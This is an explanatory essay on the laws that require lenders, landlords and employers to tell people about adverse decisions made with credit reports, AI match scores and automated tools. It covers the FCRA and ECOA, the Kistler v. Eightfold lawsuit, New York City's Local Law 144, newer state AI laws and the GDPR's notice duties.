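> **Our use of a credit report (FCRA).** Our decision was based partly on a report from Example Credit Bureau, 1 Main Street, 800-555-0100. The bureau did not make the decision and cannot tell you the reasons for it. Your credit score on 3 March was 581, on a scale from 300 to 850. The main factors that lowered it were missed payments and high card balances. You have 60 days to request a free copy of your report from the bureau, and you can dispute anything in it that is inaccurate or incomplete.
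>
> **Our reasons (ECOA).** Our principal reasons were delinquent credit obligations and length of employment.
>
> *[The standard statement on discrimination and the name of the lender's federal regulator follow.]*

The two halves can't replace each other. According to the official commentary in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender doesn't meet its duty to give reasons for a refusal by disclosing that it used a report or by listing the factors behind the credit score. For example, this lender considers how long Dana has been in her job, which the credit bureau's score leaves out.

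Dana learns from the ECOA half of the notice that the problem is unpaid debt, but not which debt or whose. The FCRA half lets her get the report, where she can see an account she never opened. She needs both to find the mistake quickly. If she were applying to rent a flat, she would get only the FCRA half, because a federal appeals court held in 2005 that a rental application isn't an application for credit.

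### Getting reasons out of a model

Choosing the principal reasons is fairly simple when a lender scores applicants by adding up points. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

Suppose the pass mark is 195 and Dana gets 110.

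| Factor | Dana | People who just passed | Shortfall | All applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 30 | 60 | 30 | 75 | 45 |
| Existing debt | 35 | 55 | 20 | 70 | 35 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 50 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 35 | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| Total | 110 | 200 | 90 | 235 | 125 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method picks her time in her job and her payment record. The second picks her payment record and her existing debt. Both answers are lawful, but the first might lead her to stay in a job she dislikes and the second to pay off a credit card.

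She also can't tell from the reasons how to get the loan. If she raised both factors from the first method to the average for applicants who barely passed, she would gain 65 points, reach 175 and still be refused. If she matched the average applicant on both factors from the second method, she would reach 190.

If a machine learning model does not assign a fixed number of points to each factor, lenders can use a second program to estimate how much each factor contributed to the score. One common approach, based on Shapley values, replaces many combinations of the applicant's details with typical ones and averages how much the score changes for each detail.

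A model might refuse people who have changed both job and address within the past year, but accept those who have changed only one. An applicant who has changed both would have got the loan if she had kept either her old job or her old flat. The Shapley method attributes the refusal equally to the two changes, so the notice lists "length of employment" and "length of residence". She would reasonably conclude that each counts against her on its own, which isn't true, and that she has to wait for both to improve, when either would be enough.

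The commentary makes this sort of misunderstanding more likely, because a lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It must name a factor that mattered, such as "age of automobile" in the commentary's example, even if the connection with repaying loans is obscure. An applicant who reads that may well wonder whether her car is too old or too new. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A short list is sensible for readers, but when a model uses hundreds of inputs, a refusal may result from many small factors, and the top four may account for little of it.

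### The circulars on AI and their withdrawal

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for adverse actions, so they can't use a model that is too complicated for them to identify those reasons accurately, and they can't defend themselves by saying they don't understand their own model. A footnote adds that programs that estimate the reasons afterwards only approximate the model. The lender has to be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may not be possible with the most opaque models.

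The circular gave two main purposes for the notice, both of which depend on the stated reasons being accurate. Lenders who know they will have to explain themselves are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their finances or correct a mistake.

A second circular, from September 2023, concerned the sample forms in Regulation B, which contain a checklist of common reasons. The regulation already forbids lenders from simply ticking the closest reason. In the copy on CustomsMobile, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The circular applied the same idea to newer kinds of data. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, for instance, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

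On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, 2025). They included both circulars and the 2021 opinion against careless name-matching, the one closest to Dana's problem. In the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), acting director Russell Vought argued that the agency should issue guidance only when it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. He added that the CFPB was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require, so it had less need for guidance.

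The withdrawal didn't repeal the duty to give reasons. NCLC (2025) pointed out that the statutes, regulations and official commentary all stayed the same, and that the CFPB didn't criticise the reasoning of any particular circular. NCLC is a consumer law group with a strong incentive to read the withdrawal narrowly, but the text supports it on this point. The 2022 circular mostly applied words that are still in Regulation B. A lender that wrote "our algorithm declined you" would be breaking the law in December 2026, as it would have been in 2022, though it now has less reason to fear the CFPB.

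The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, and the changes took effect on 21 July. According to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, the rule makes three main changes, none of which concerns adverse action notices. The most important is that ECOA no longer covers disparate impact, where a policy treats everyone alike but disadvantages one group without good reason. Two lawsuits are challenging the rule. One is in Washington, D.C., and two civic organisations filed the other in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer's (2026) *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

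The change affects what people can do with the reasons they get. Suppose a lender refuses recent arrivals to a district, most of whom are immigrants, and truthfully gives "length of residence" as its reason. Before July, an applicant could have used that reason as a starting point for a disparate impact claim under Regulation B. Now she would have to show that the lender meant to discriminate, unless the courts strike down the rule or she can rely on another law.

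Each applicant will still get her own reasons, but regulators and the public will also find it harder to notice when many applicants are refused for the same ones. Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* reports that lenders will no longer have to include reasons for refusal in the small business loan data they give the government. The CFPB has also decided to stop publishing people's own accounts in its complaint database, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*.

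### How often the files are wrong

The best evidence on errors in credit reports is old. The 2003 law that required the study of notices also required the FTC to measure the accuracy of credit reports. The agency released the main results in February 2013, in a report dated December 2012.

The researchers recruited 1,001 people and obtained their reports from the three big credit bureaus, nearly 3,000 reports in all. A trained helper checked the reports with each participant for errors that could affect a credit score. Participants who found one disputed it in the ordinary way, and the researchers then checked whether the bureau changed the report and whether the score changed.

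| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found at least one potentially material error | 26% |
| Had a report changed after a dispute | 21% |
| Had a score change as a result | 13% |
| Moved into a better credit risk tier | 5% |

About one in 20 participants had a score change of more than 25 points, and one in 250 had a change of more than 100. If 5% of 200 million people with credit files were in the wrong risk tier, that would be ten million people, many of whom would be paying too much for their loans.

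The true error rate could be higher or lower. A bureau must delete an item it can't verify, so a changed report doesn't prove that the original was wrong. But the bureaus may also have rejected some justified disputes. When the FTC followed up with people whose disputes had not been fully resolved, about 70% still believed that something in their report was false.

Participants in the study didn't need an adverse action notice to find these errors, because someone went through their files with them. An ordinary person may have no reason to check her file until a lender refuses her, and she then has to do it alone. The study is therefore good evidence that files contain errors, but not that notices help people find them.

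Later figures are less rigorous. In 2021 the magazine Consumer Reports asked nearly 6,000 volunteers to check their files, and 34% found at least one error. The errors included wrong addresses and other details that don't affect a score, and people who suspected a problem may have been more likely to volunteer. The CFPB found that the three big bureaus reported giving relief in under 2% of the complaints it examined for 2021, down from nearly 25% in 2019.

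Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, reports that the CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than double the 3.2 million of the year before. Most complaints in recent years have been about credit reporting. The agency blames the increase on social media influencers and on credit repair firms, which file complaints for paying customers. This is plausible, because credit reports can't have become twice as bad in a year. But so many dubious complaints also make it easier for a bureau to overlook a genuine one from someone like Dana.

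### A bought report and a web search

This helps Dana only if the owner bought a report. In the original story, his own assistant searched the web, found the same eviction and made the same mistake. The FCRA notice requirement almost certainly doesn't apply in that case, because no consumer reporting agency was involved. The owner isn't one, since he gathered the information for himself and not to supply it to others. The assistant's vendor charges fees and evaluates information about people, but it built a general tool and would argue that it doesn't do this "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports".

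That argument would be weaker for a vendor that advertised its assistant for screening tenants. In 2012 the people-search company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had marketed profiles to employers without following the FCRA, even though its website carried a disclaimer. Job applicants are now making a related argument against the hiring software company Eightfold. Neither case helps much against an owner who types Dana's name into an ordinary chatbot.

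Dana would have more rights if the same search had led a lender to refuse her a loan. Section 1681m also requires notice when the information comes from someone other than a consumer reporting agency, but only for consumer credit. The lender would have to tell her that she could ask, within 60 days, for the "nature of the information" it relied on. ECOA would also entitle her to the lender's specific reasons.

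| | Owner buys a screening report | Owner's assistant searches the web | Lender's assistant searches the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Dana hears without asking | That the report counted against her, and who supplied it | Nothing | That the lender refused her, with its reasons or an offer to supply them |
| What she can ask for | A free copy of the report | Nothing under these laws | The nature of the outside information |
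| Who has to investigate a mistake | The screening company | Nobody | Nobody, though the lender may reconsider |
| Whether a correction reaches others | Yes, if she asks the company to send it | No | No |

PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that a borrower refused credit over an ordinary record, such as her rental history, has different rights depending on how the lender got it. If it came from a consumer reporting agency, the lender must name the agency. If a former landlord sent it directly, she gets the weaker right to ask. She cannot know which happened until the lender tells her.

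Tying the notice duty to agencies made some sense in 1970, because they held the dangerous files and a rule for everyone who passed on an opinion would have covered gossip between neighbours. The FCRA still exempts a report about the sender's own dealings with someone, so one landlord can tell another that Dana paid late without triggering any of these duties. But an owner with an AI assistant can now put together something like an agency's report in a few minutes, and he owes Dana less than an owner who pays a regulated company, which must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports accurate. A housing law meant to protect Dana rather than to regulate agencies would attach the duty to the refusal, wherever the information came from, as section 1681m already does for credit.

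### Scores for returning goods

Even a company that sells scores about millions of people can fall outside the FCRA. The Retail Equation makes software that helps shops decide whether to accept returned goods. In *Hayden v. The Retail Equation*, customers alleged that twelve retailers had shared their data with the company, which used it to give each customer a "customer risk score" for fraudulent returns. According to Inside Class Actions, a law firm's blog, the complaint said the data included purchase histories, identification documents and information from social media.

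A federal court in California dismissed the FCRA claim, holding that the scores weren't consumer reports because they had no bearing on anyone's eligibility for credit. A store that accepts a return isn't lending the customer money. The court ruled this way even though The Retail Equation described itself as a "consumer reporting agency" that produced "consumer reports".

The score counts as consequential under the four conditions. It predicts whether a particular customer is dishonest, a shop relies on it, and the customer may be left with a $300 coat that doesn't fit. She would surely go to some trouble to correct a mistake. If several shops use the same company, a false suspicion could also affect how each of them treats her, which was the problem with the old credit files.

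The court's focus on credit is open to question. The definition of a consumer report also covers eligibility for other purposes, including a business need in a transaction that the consumer initiated. A customer who returns a coat has arguably initiated such a transaction. The opposing view is that people aren't "eligible" for refunds in the way they are for loans or flats. If they were, almost any fraud check in a shop could become a consumer report.

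The court did let the customers' invasion of privacy claim go ahead. It found that combining social media data with purchase records to build individual profiles went beyond routine commercial behaviour. The claim might eventually win them damages or stop the sharing, but it doesn't require the shop to tell the next customer why it refused her coat.

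## Notice to job applicants and workers

A job applicant who never hears back usually has no way to find out why. The employer may have promoted someone internally or cancelled the post, or its software may have ranked her so low that nobody opened her application. Built In, a technology careers site, cites a survey of more than 1,000 job seekers by the jobs platform Monster, in which 77% worried that software would filter out their résumé before a human saw it. The survey doesn't show how often this happens.

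American employers must tell applicants when a background check counts against them. Two applicants are asking a federal court to extend those rules to AI scores. New York City and several states have written separate rules for AI.

### Notice before a rejection

The FCRA is stricter with employers than with landlords. Suppose Dana applies to be a bookkeeper at a dental clinic, and the clinic wants a credit report on her. The clinic must then follow a set procedure, which Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* sets out in a lawsuit against the hiring software company Eightfold:

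1. The clinic tells Dana, in a document that contains nothing else, that it will get a consumer report on her. She has to authorise this.
2. The clinic certifies to the reporting agency that it has done so, that it will follow the remaining steps, and that it won't use the report to discriminate illegally. Only then may the agency supply the report.
3. If the clinic intends to reject Dana even partly because of the report, it first sends her a copy and a description of her rights.
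4. Once it has rejected her, it sends the same kind of adverse action notice that a landlord would owe her.

Unlike a tenant, Dana gets a copy of the report before the clinic turns her down, so if it contains her namesake's unpaid debts, she can point out the mistake while the clinic can still change its mind. But the Act doesn't say how long the clinic must wait. Employers commonly allow about five business days, while the agency normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, so Dana would be wise to send her proof to the clinic as well as to the agency. The clinic doesn't have to believe her or keep the job open.

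An applicant's right to refuse authorisation protects her less, since an employer can generally drop her if she refuses. Courts have still been strict about the form of the disclosure. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that an employer broke the law by including a liability waiver in the disclosure document.

As with tenants, all this applies only if an outside company supplies the report, not if the clinic's manager looks Dana up online. An AI hiring tool falls somewhere between the two, because an outside company builds and runs it but the employer uses it like its own software.

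### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal and didn't get an interview. Sruti Bhaumik, who has worked in project management for over ten years, applied to Microsoft for a job in responsible AI and received an automated rejection two days later. According to their complaint, neither employer showed them a report or told them of any right to dispute one. The application pages did hint at Eightfold's involvement, since the link for Kistler's applications included "eightfold.ai/careers" and Bhaumik had to sign in through a site that Eightfold controlled.

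Job applicants sued Eightfold in a California state court on 20 January 2026, on behalf of everyone in the United States whom its tools had evaluated for a job. Kistler, one of the plaintiffs, told the New York Times, "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me," according to the National Law Review.

The complaint alleges that Eightfold compiles hidden dossiers by combining what applicants submit with employers' data and material from third parties, including social media profiles, location data and records of online activity. Eightfold's privacy policy, as the complaint quotes it, also mentions inferences about a person's attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the tool allegedly labels applicants with terms such as "team player" and "introvert".

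From this material the software calculates a "match score" between 0 and 5, in steps of half a point. The complaint reconstructs the method from a post by one of Eightfold's engineers:

1. A language model compares the job description with the applicant's skills and past jobs. It can recognise, for instance, that a machine learning engineer at a payments company and a data scientist at an insurer may do similar work.
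2. The software calculates more specific features. These include the overlap in skills, how well the job fits the person's career so far and the titles they might hold later, how likely they are to join a company of this kind, and how closely they resemble the hiring manager and successful employees.
3. A model combines the features into a prediction, having learned from tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs whose outcomes are known.

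Employers can then sort applicants by score and, according to the complaint, typically look only at those near the top. Applicants could easily correct some of these features. For example, someone the software rates as unlikely to join a large payments company could point out that they have applied to one.

The applicants argue that the scores and rankings are consumer reports and that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency. Their main claim is that Eightfold supplied reports without making employers certify that they would follow the FCRA's steps. PayPal and Microsoft aren't defendants, but if Eightfold had required this, both companies would have had to promise to tell applicants about the reports and to send copies before rejecting anyone.

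The FCRA allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for a willful violation, without proof of loss. With a class of 100,000 applicants and one violation each, Eightfold would owe between $10 million and $100 million. The complaint also relies on a California law that sets a minimum of $10,000 per person, but that minimum doesn't apply in class actions like this one.

Eightfold denies the allegations. It says its platform uses data that candidates deliberately share or that its customers provide, and, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, that it doesn't scrape social media. After moving the case to federal court, it asked in April for the case to be dismissed. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises its argument that the FCRA doesn't cover software that analyses information people provide, when employers use the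 results internally. In a July brief, described in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), the company added that it neither compiles dossiers from outside sources nor sells reports.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the motion on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled when the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) reviewed the case about a month later.

### Is a match score a consumer report?

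A match score fits much of the statutory definition because it concerns a particular applicant's abilities and prospects, and employers use it to decide whom to consider. The Act covers "employment purposes", which it defines as evaluating someone for employment, promotion, reassignment or retention. The customers who sued The Retail Equation lost because the court didn't count refunds among the purposes the Act covers. A forecast can qualify too. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that courts have long applied the Act to reports containing opinions, and in some circumstances to predictive ones.

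Eightfold has a better argument that it isn't an agency under the Act, whose definition covers only companies that set out to supply reports to others. When an employer ranks applicants in a spreadsheet, nobody thinks the maker of the spreadsheet software has furnished a report. Eightfold says its customers build its software into their own systems and use it for themselves. ZwillGen thinks a court might accept this if most of the data came from the employer, or if applicants supplied it and so controlled what the software received.

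Unlike a spreadsheet company, however, Eightfold allegedly adds to what the employer already knows. The complaint says the company keeps data from one employer's applicants and can use it to evaluate people who apply elsewhere. It also says Eightfold's privacy policy names LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow as sources for candidate profiles.

The outcome may depend on how Eightfold uses such data. If it looked up Kistler's LinkedIn page and added facts to her profile, it was doing roughly what a background check company does. But if it used data about other people's careers only to train its model, every fact in Kistler's report could have come from her own résumé, and Eightfold would have supplied only the conclusion. The Act might still apply in that case, because it covers "evaluating" information as well as assembling it.

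That reading could be too broad. The makers of general chatbots also train their models on data about strangers, and a recruiter can paste a résumé into one and ask for a score out of five. A chatbot company could reply that it built a general tool. Eightfold would find that argument harder to make because it advertises the match score to recruiters.

Kistler and Bhaumik can't settle the factual question themselves because they have never seen their scores or profiles. They therefore make many of their allegations "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but doesn't know at first hand. They can demand the records if the judge lets the case proceed, but if she dismisses it, they may never find out what the employers saw.

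An earlier case from the same federal court concerned LinkedIn's Reference Search. Tracee Sweet interviewed for a hospitality job and heard that the company would hire her, but it then decided not to. When she asked why, the general manager told her the company had checked some references. She later suspected that it had found them through Reference Search, which gave paying users the names of people who might have worked with an applicant. LinkedIn didn't tell members when somebody ran a search on them. Sweet and three others sued, arguing that the search results were consumer reports.

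Magistrate Judge Grewal (2015), in *Sweet et al v. Linkedin Corporation*, dismissed their claims for four reasons, and they carry over to Eightfold unevenly.

| Reason for dismissing the LinkedIn claims | Does it help Eightfold? |
|---|---|
| Members' job histories came solely from LinkedIn's own dealings with them, which the FCRA exempts | Only if its reports contain nothing from outside sources |
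| Members gave LinkedIn their histories in order to share them | Partly, since applicants want employers to see their résumés but haven't asked for a score |
| The list of possible references revealed nothing about the applicant's character or way of living | No, because the score describes the applicant |
| Employers used the list to find people to ask, much like a telephone directory | No, if they use the score itself to choose whom to consider |

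Grewal contrasted LinkedIn with Spokeo, a people-search company whose reports contained information that their subject had apparently not volunteered. Eightfold is closer to Spokeo if the applicants' account is right. If Eightfold's own account is right, it falls between the two, because applicants volunteer their résumés but Eightfold then turns them into a judgment.

The LinkedIn decision doesn't bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers. At this stage she has to assume that the applicants' factual claims are true, which favours them. But Grewal had to do the same, and he still dismissed the case because the plaintiffs' own description of Reference Search undermined their legal argument. Eightfold could try a similar approach, because the complaint quotes a passage from Eightfold's documents saying that the match score is "not a stand-alone score for a candidate" but a comparison with a particular job.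 That argument would be weak, since a judgment about how well Kistler fits a job is still a judgment about Kistler.

The CFPB took a view close to the applicants' in a 2024 circular on "background dossiers" and algorithmic scores for workers. It said a company could be assembling or evaluating consumer information if it collected people's data to train a scoring algorithm, or if it generated scores with data from public sources or other employers. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the court can still reach the same conclusion.

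The withdrawal might matter more for damages. The complaint cites the circular as evidence that Eightfold knew what the law required and willfully violated it. But the applications it dates are from July and December 2025, after the CFPB had withdrawn the circular. Even if Eightfold loses on the definitions, it could argue that its reading was reasonable at the time. The applicants can answer that the Act's wording was clear enough, and that the Federal Trade Commission had issued similar warnings about background screening as early as 2013.

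TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), an opinion piece, objects that the applicants are asking a court to stretch decades-old laws to cover a question that legislators should decide. But Congress did have computers in mind when it passed the FCRA in 1970. The complaint quotes a speech in which Representative Leonor Sullivan warned that people's lives could become "impersonal 'blips'" in "a stolid and unthinking machine". She was worried that false records could make someone unemployable, which is only part of what worries people about AI scores. Leaving the matter to legislators would also mean weaker notice for now. According to ZwillGen, no state law on AI in hiring requires nearly as much as the FCRA would.

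### What applicants would gain if Kistler won

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, the employer sorts them by match score, and a recruiter reads the top 50. If the scores are consumer reports, the other 950 should each get a copy of their report before the employer rejects them and a final notice afterwards. Software could send those 1,900 messages cheaply, but the employer would have to set up a process for replies and accept some delay.

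An applicant who learned that the software had missed one of her skills could correct the mistake, but she would have more trouble disputing the score. The FCRA lets people challenge information that is inaccurate or incomplete, and it is hard to show that "2.5 out of 5" is inaccurate when nobody knows how well she would have done the job. Eightfold could correct her list of skills, run the model again and get the same number.

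Employers could also avoid these duties by building their own models. If Microsoft scored applicants with software it had written, using only its own data and their résumés, no outside company would be supplying a report. The FCRA then wouldn't require notice, even though applicants would face the same sort of judgment.

If the federal court decided that the applicants had suffered no concrete harm, as the Supreme Court did for most of the class in the TransUnion case, the case would probably continue, because it would normally go back to state court. *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026) reports that a California appeals court ruled in August that people suing there under the FCRA don't need a concrete injury, although the state's appeals courts disagree on this.

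Applicants can also get access to a vendor's records by suing for discrimination, but this takes years. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in February 2023 against another company whose software screens applicants, the two sides were still exchanging evidence in mid-2026, according to Epstein Becker Green. A magistrate judge ruled in May that lawyer-client privilege may protect some of the bias tests Workday ran at its lawyers' direction, but not the underlying facts about how its tools performed. One plaintiff alleges that the tools penalise gaps in employment that tend to come from medical leave. If a report had mentioned such a gap before the rejection, the applicant could have explained it then.

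### New York City's missing notices

New York City has had a law specifically about hiring algorithms since 2023. Local Law 144 covers an "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that gives a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

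The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool on them. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. It must also let candidates request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The employer can meet the notice requirement with a general statement on its careers page. Applicants therefore get a use notice but never learn their scores.

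For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

These figures may not show widespread disobedience, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence, including human judgment. The employer makes that assessment itself and doesn't have to publish it.

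Suppose two employers use the same software. One chooses whom to interview based only on the software's score, so the law applies. The other weights the score at 40%, a recruiter's reading of the résumé at 40% and a skills test at 20%. Because the score doesn't outweigh the recruiter's reading, the second employer doesn't have to get the software audited or notify applicants, although a low score could easily keep someone from getting the job. An applicant who finds no notice can't tell whether the employer uses no AI, uses it in a way the rules don't cover, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance".

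The complaint against Eightfold cites a press estimate that 38% of large companies use AI to match and rank applicants. If the same were true of the 391 employers, about 149 of them would have had such software, and at least 131 of those would have published no audit. Yet all 131 could have been obeying the law if each had given enough weight to something else. (The estimate covers companies with more than 5,000 employees across the country, so the real number in the sample could be quite different.)

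Employers also have a reason to read the rules narrowly. The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Lawyers often treat anything under 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the audits the students found had ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided the law didn't apply to them and published nothing.

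The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but it received only two about these tools during the audit period. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, staff sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance.

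The city can't take the shortage of complaints as a sign that employers are obeying the law. An applicant has to know or suspect that an employer used a tool before she can complain about a missing notice, and the notice is what would have told her. The word "potential" in the auditors' finding also matters, because they faced some of the same uncertainty as the students. But that uncertainty alone can't explain the difference between one case and 17, since both teams were looking at the same companies.

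The city could require every employer above a certain size to publish either an audit or a short signed statement explaining why it doesn't need one. Publishing neither would then be a clear violation. An employer that used a ranking tool but gave equal weight to its recruiters' opinions would have to say so. Some employers would still lie, but a false statement is much easier to investigate than no statement.

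### Newer state laws

Since then, Illinois, Connecticut and California have passed laws that require some notice about AI at work. The laws differ in what workers are told and when.

| Law | When the person hears | What the person learns |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | At least ten business days before the employer uses the tool | That a tool will assess them, and for which characteristics |
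| Illinois HB 3773, in force since January 2026 | When the employer uses AI, with the exact timing unsettled | That the employer uses AI in decisions such as hiring or firing |
| Connecticut SB 5, with individual notices from October 2027 | When they deal with the tool | Its name and purpose, the data it uses and how it assesses them |
| California SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026 | After a decision to fire or discipline them | That an automated system played a part in the decision |

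Illinois's HB 3773 requires employers to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions about hiring, firing, discipline, tenure or training. Epstein Becker Green points out that an employer can break this rule even if its AI hasn't discriminated against anyone. The law doesn't specify what the notice must contain. On 15 May 2026 the state's human rights department proposed rules that would have required employers to disclose the AI product and its developer, the decision and the types of job it affected, the purpose of using it, and the categories of personal data involved. The department withdrew the proposal on 2 June and cancelled the public hearing. Epstein Becker Green still recommends the draft as the best available guide for employers.

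The Illinois draft would have applied whenever AI was used to "influence or facilitate" a covered decision. With a trigger that broad, an employer could hardly use AI to rank applicants and claim that the rule didn't apply, so an applicant could infer much more from the absence of a notice than she can in New York. But almost every large employer would have to post a notice, and an applicant learns very little from "we use AI in hiring" if she finds it on 95 of the 100 careers pages she visits. Details such as the product's name would then be the useful part, because she could recognise one vendor behind several rejections.

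Connecticut's SB 5 requires detailed notice. Epstein Becker Green advises employers to state in writing the tool's trade name, its purpose, the decision it will affect, the categories of personal data it will analyse, how it will assess them, and how to contact the employer. Employers don't have to give notice if a "reasonable person" would find it obvious that they were dealing with such technology, but the law doesn't define that standard. The duty applies to tools that interact directly with applicants or employees, so it clearly covers a chatbot that conducts interviews but might not cover a program that sorts résumés in the background. If it doesn't, the applicants who most need notice might not get it. Until the end of 2027, the state's attorney general will give employers a chance to correct violations before taking formal action.

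An earlier part of SB 5 took effect on 1 October 2026. An employer planning a mass layoff large enough to require notice under federal law must tell the state labour department whether AI or other technology contributed to it. This applies even if software did not help choose who would be laid off, such as when an employer closes a call centre after automating its work. The notice goes to the state and gives individual workers no information about how their employer judged them.

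California's SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, covers current workers. Epstein Becker Green, writing shortly before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, said it stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline people. A human must oversee these decisions and independently verify the basis for them, and employers can't use such systems to predict workers' behaviour. The bill also covers independent contractors, lets workers sue, and sets a $500 civil penalty for each violation.

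The duty to notify is broader than the ban on relying solely on software. It applies when an employer uses an automated system in a decision to fire or discipline someone, even if a person makes the final choice. Suppose software flags a warehouse packer as too slow, and her manager checks the figures and fires her. The manager's check may satisfy the rule on human oversight, but the employer still has to tell her about the software. She could then point out that her scanner had been broken for a week, but she would already have lost her job. Under the FCRA, an employer using an outside company's report would have had to give her a copy before making the decision.

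Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in October 2025. That bill would have required employers to give workers written notice at least 30 days before introducing an automated system for employment decisions. Employers would also have had to tell applicants if they used such a system in hiring, and to notify workers after a firing or disciplinary decision that relied mainly on one. Newsom objected to the bill's "unfocused notification requirements", which he thought would burden even businesses that used harmless tools.

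His objection has some force. A shop assistant doesn't need a letter each time her employer changes the software that helps plan shifts, and workers who received many such letters would probably stop reading them. Notice after a dismissal is more useful to her because it concerns a decision about her, and dismissals are far rarer than software updates. But legislators could have excluded the harmless tools by limiting SB 7 to important decisions. When they narrowed the bill to firing and discipline, they also dropped its notice to applicants, so under SB 947 Kistler would have received no notice about her applications to PayPal. For hiring, Californians will have to rely mainly on the state's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

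## General notice laws in the European Union, Colorado and California

Whether American credit and hiring laws apply depends mostly on who supplied a report or what kind of decision it informed. The European Union's privacy law applies more broadly, to the use of personal data. New laws in Colorado and California apply to automated systems that help make decisions in several fields. All three jurisdictions' laws cover people whom the older rules miss, but they differ on how much a system must contribute to a decision before they require notice.

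Suppose Dana applies for a front desk job with a large hotel chain. Software scores her application 41 out of 100 and recommends against an interview. A recruiter reads the recommendation, looks through the application for two minutes and turns her down. What Dana is told about the software depends on where the hotel is and how the recruiter reviewed her application.

### Notice about data in the GDPR

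The GDPR puts its notice duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The regulation covers a landlord with one flat as well as a bank, but exempts purely personal or household activity.

When a controller collects data from the person herself, Article 13 requires it to tell her at that moment who it is, what it will use the data for and on what legal basis, who will receive the data, how long the data will be kept and what rights she has. It can leave out anything she already knows. Job applicants usually get this information through a link to a privacy policy, which is a use notice at best.

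Article 14 covers data from anywhere else, such as a web search. Dana can't know that the owner's assistant has looked her up, so the owner has to tell her which categories of data he has and where they came from, including whether the source was public. Even if he hasn't made a decision about her, he must do so within a reasonable period of at most a month, or sooner if he writes to her or passes the data on before then. In its 2024 *Másdi* ruling, about Hungarian immunity certificates, the CJEU also applied Article 14 to data that a controller generates itself. By that reasoning, the article covers Dana's risk rating as well as the search results behind it.

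Article 14 comes closer than the other general laws to requiring a judgment notice, but the owner could comply by writing "court records" and "tenant risk ratings", without saying what the record was or how she scored. The notice would tell her whom to ask, but to find out about the eviction she would have to request a copy of her data under Article 15. The controller normally has a month to answer and can't charge for it.

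National regulators can fine a controller up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching any of these articles. People can also complain to the regulator, sue the controller, and claim compensation for damage, which can include distress.

### Disproportionate effort

A controller can skip the Article 14 notice if giving it would be impossible or take "disproportionate effort", or to the extent that notice would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. The GDPR's preamble lists the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards as relevant factors. A controller that skips notice on these grounds must protect people in other ways, including by making the information public. Separate exceptions cover professional secrecy and data that the law expressly requires someone to obtain or disclose.

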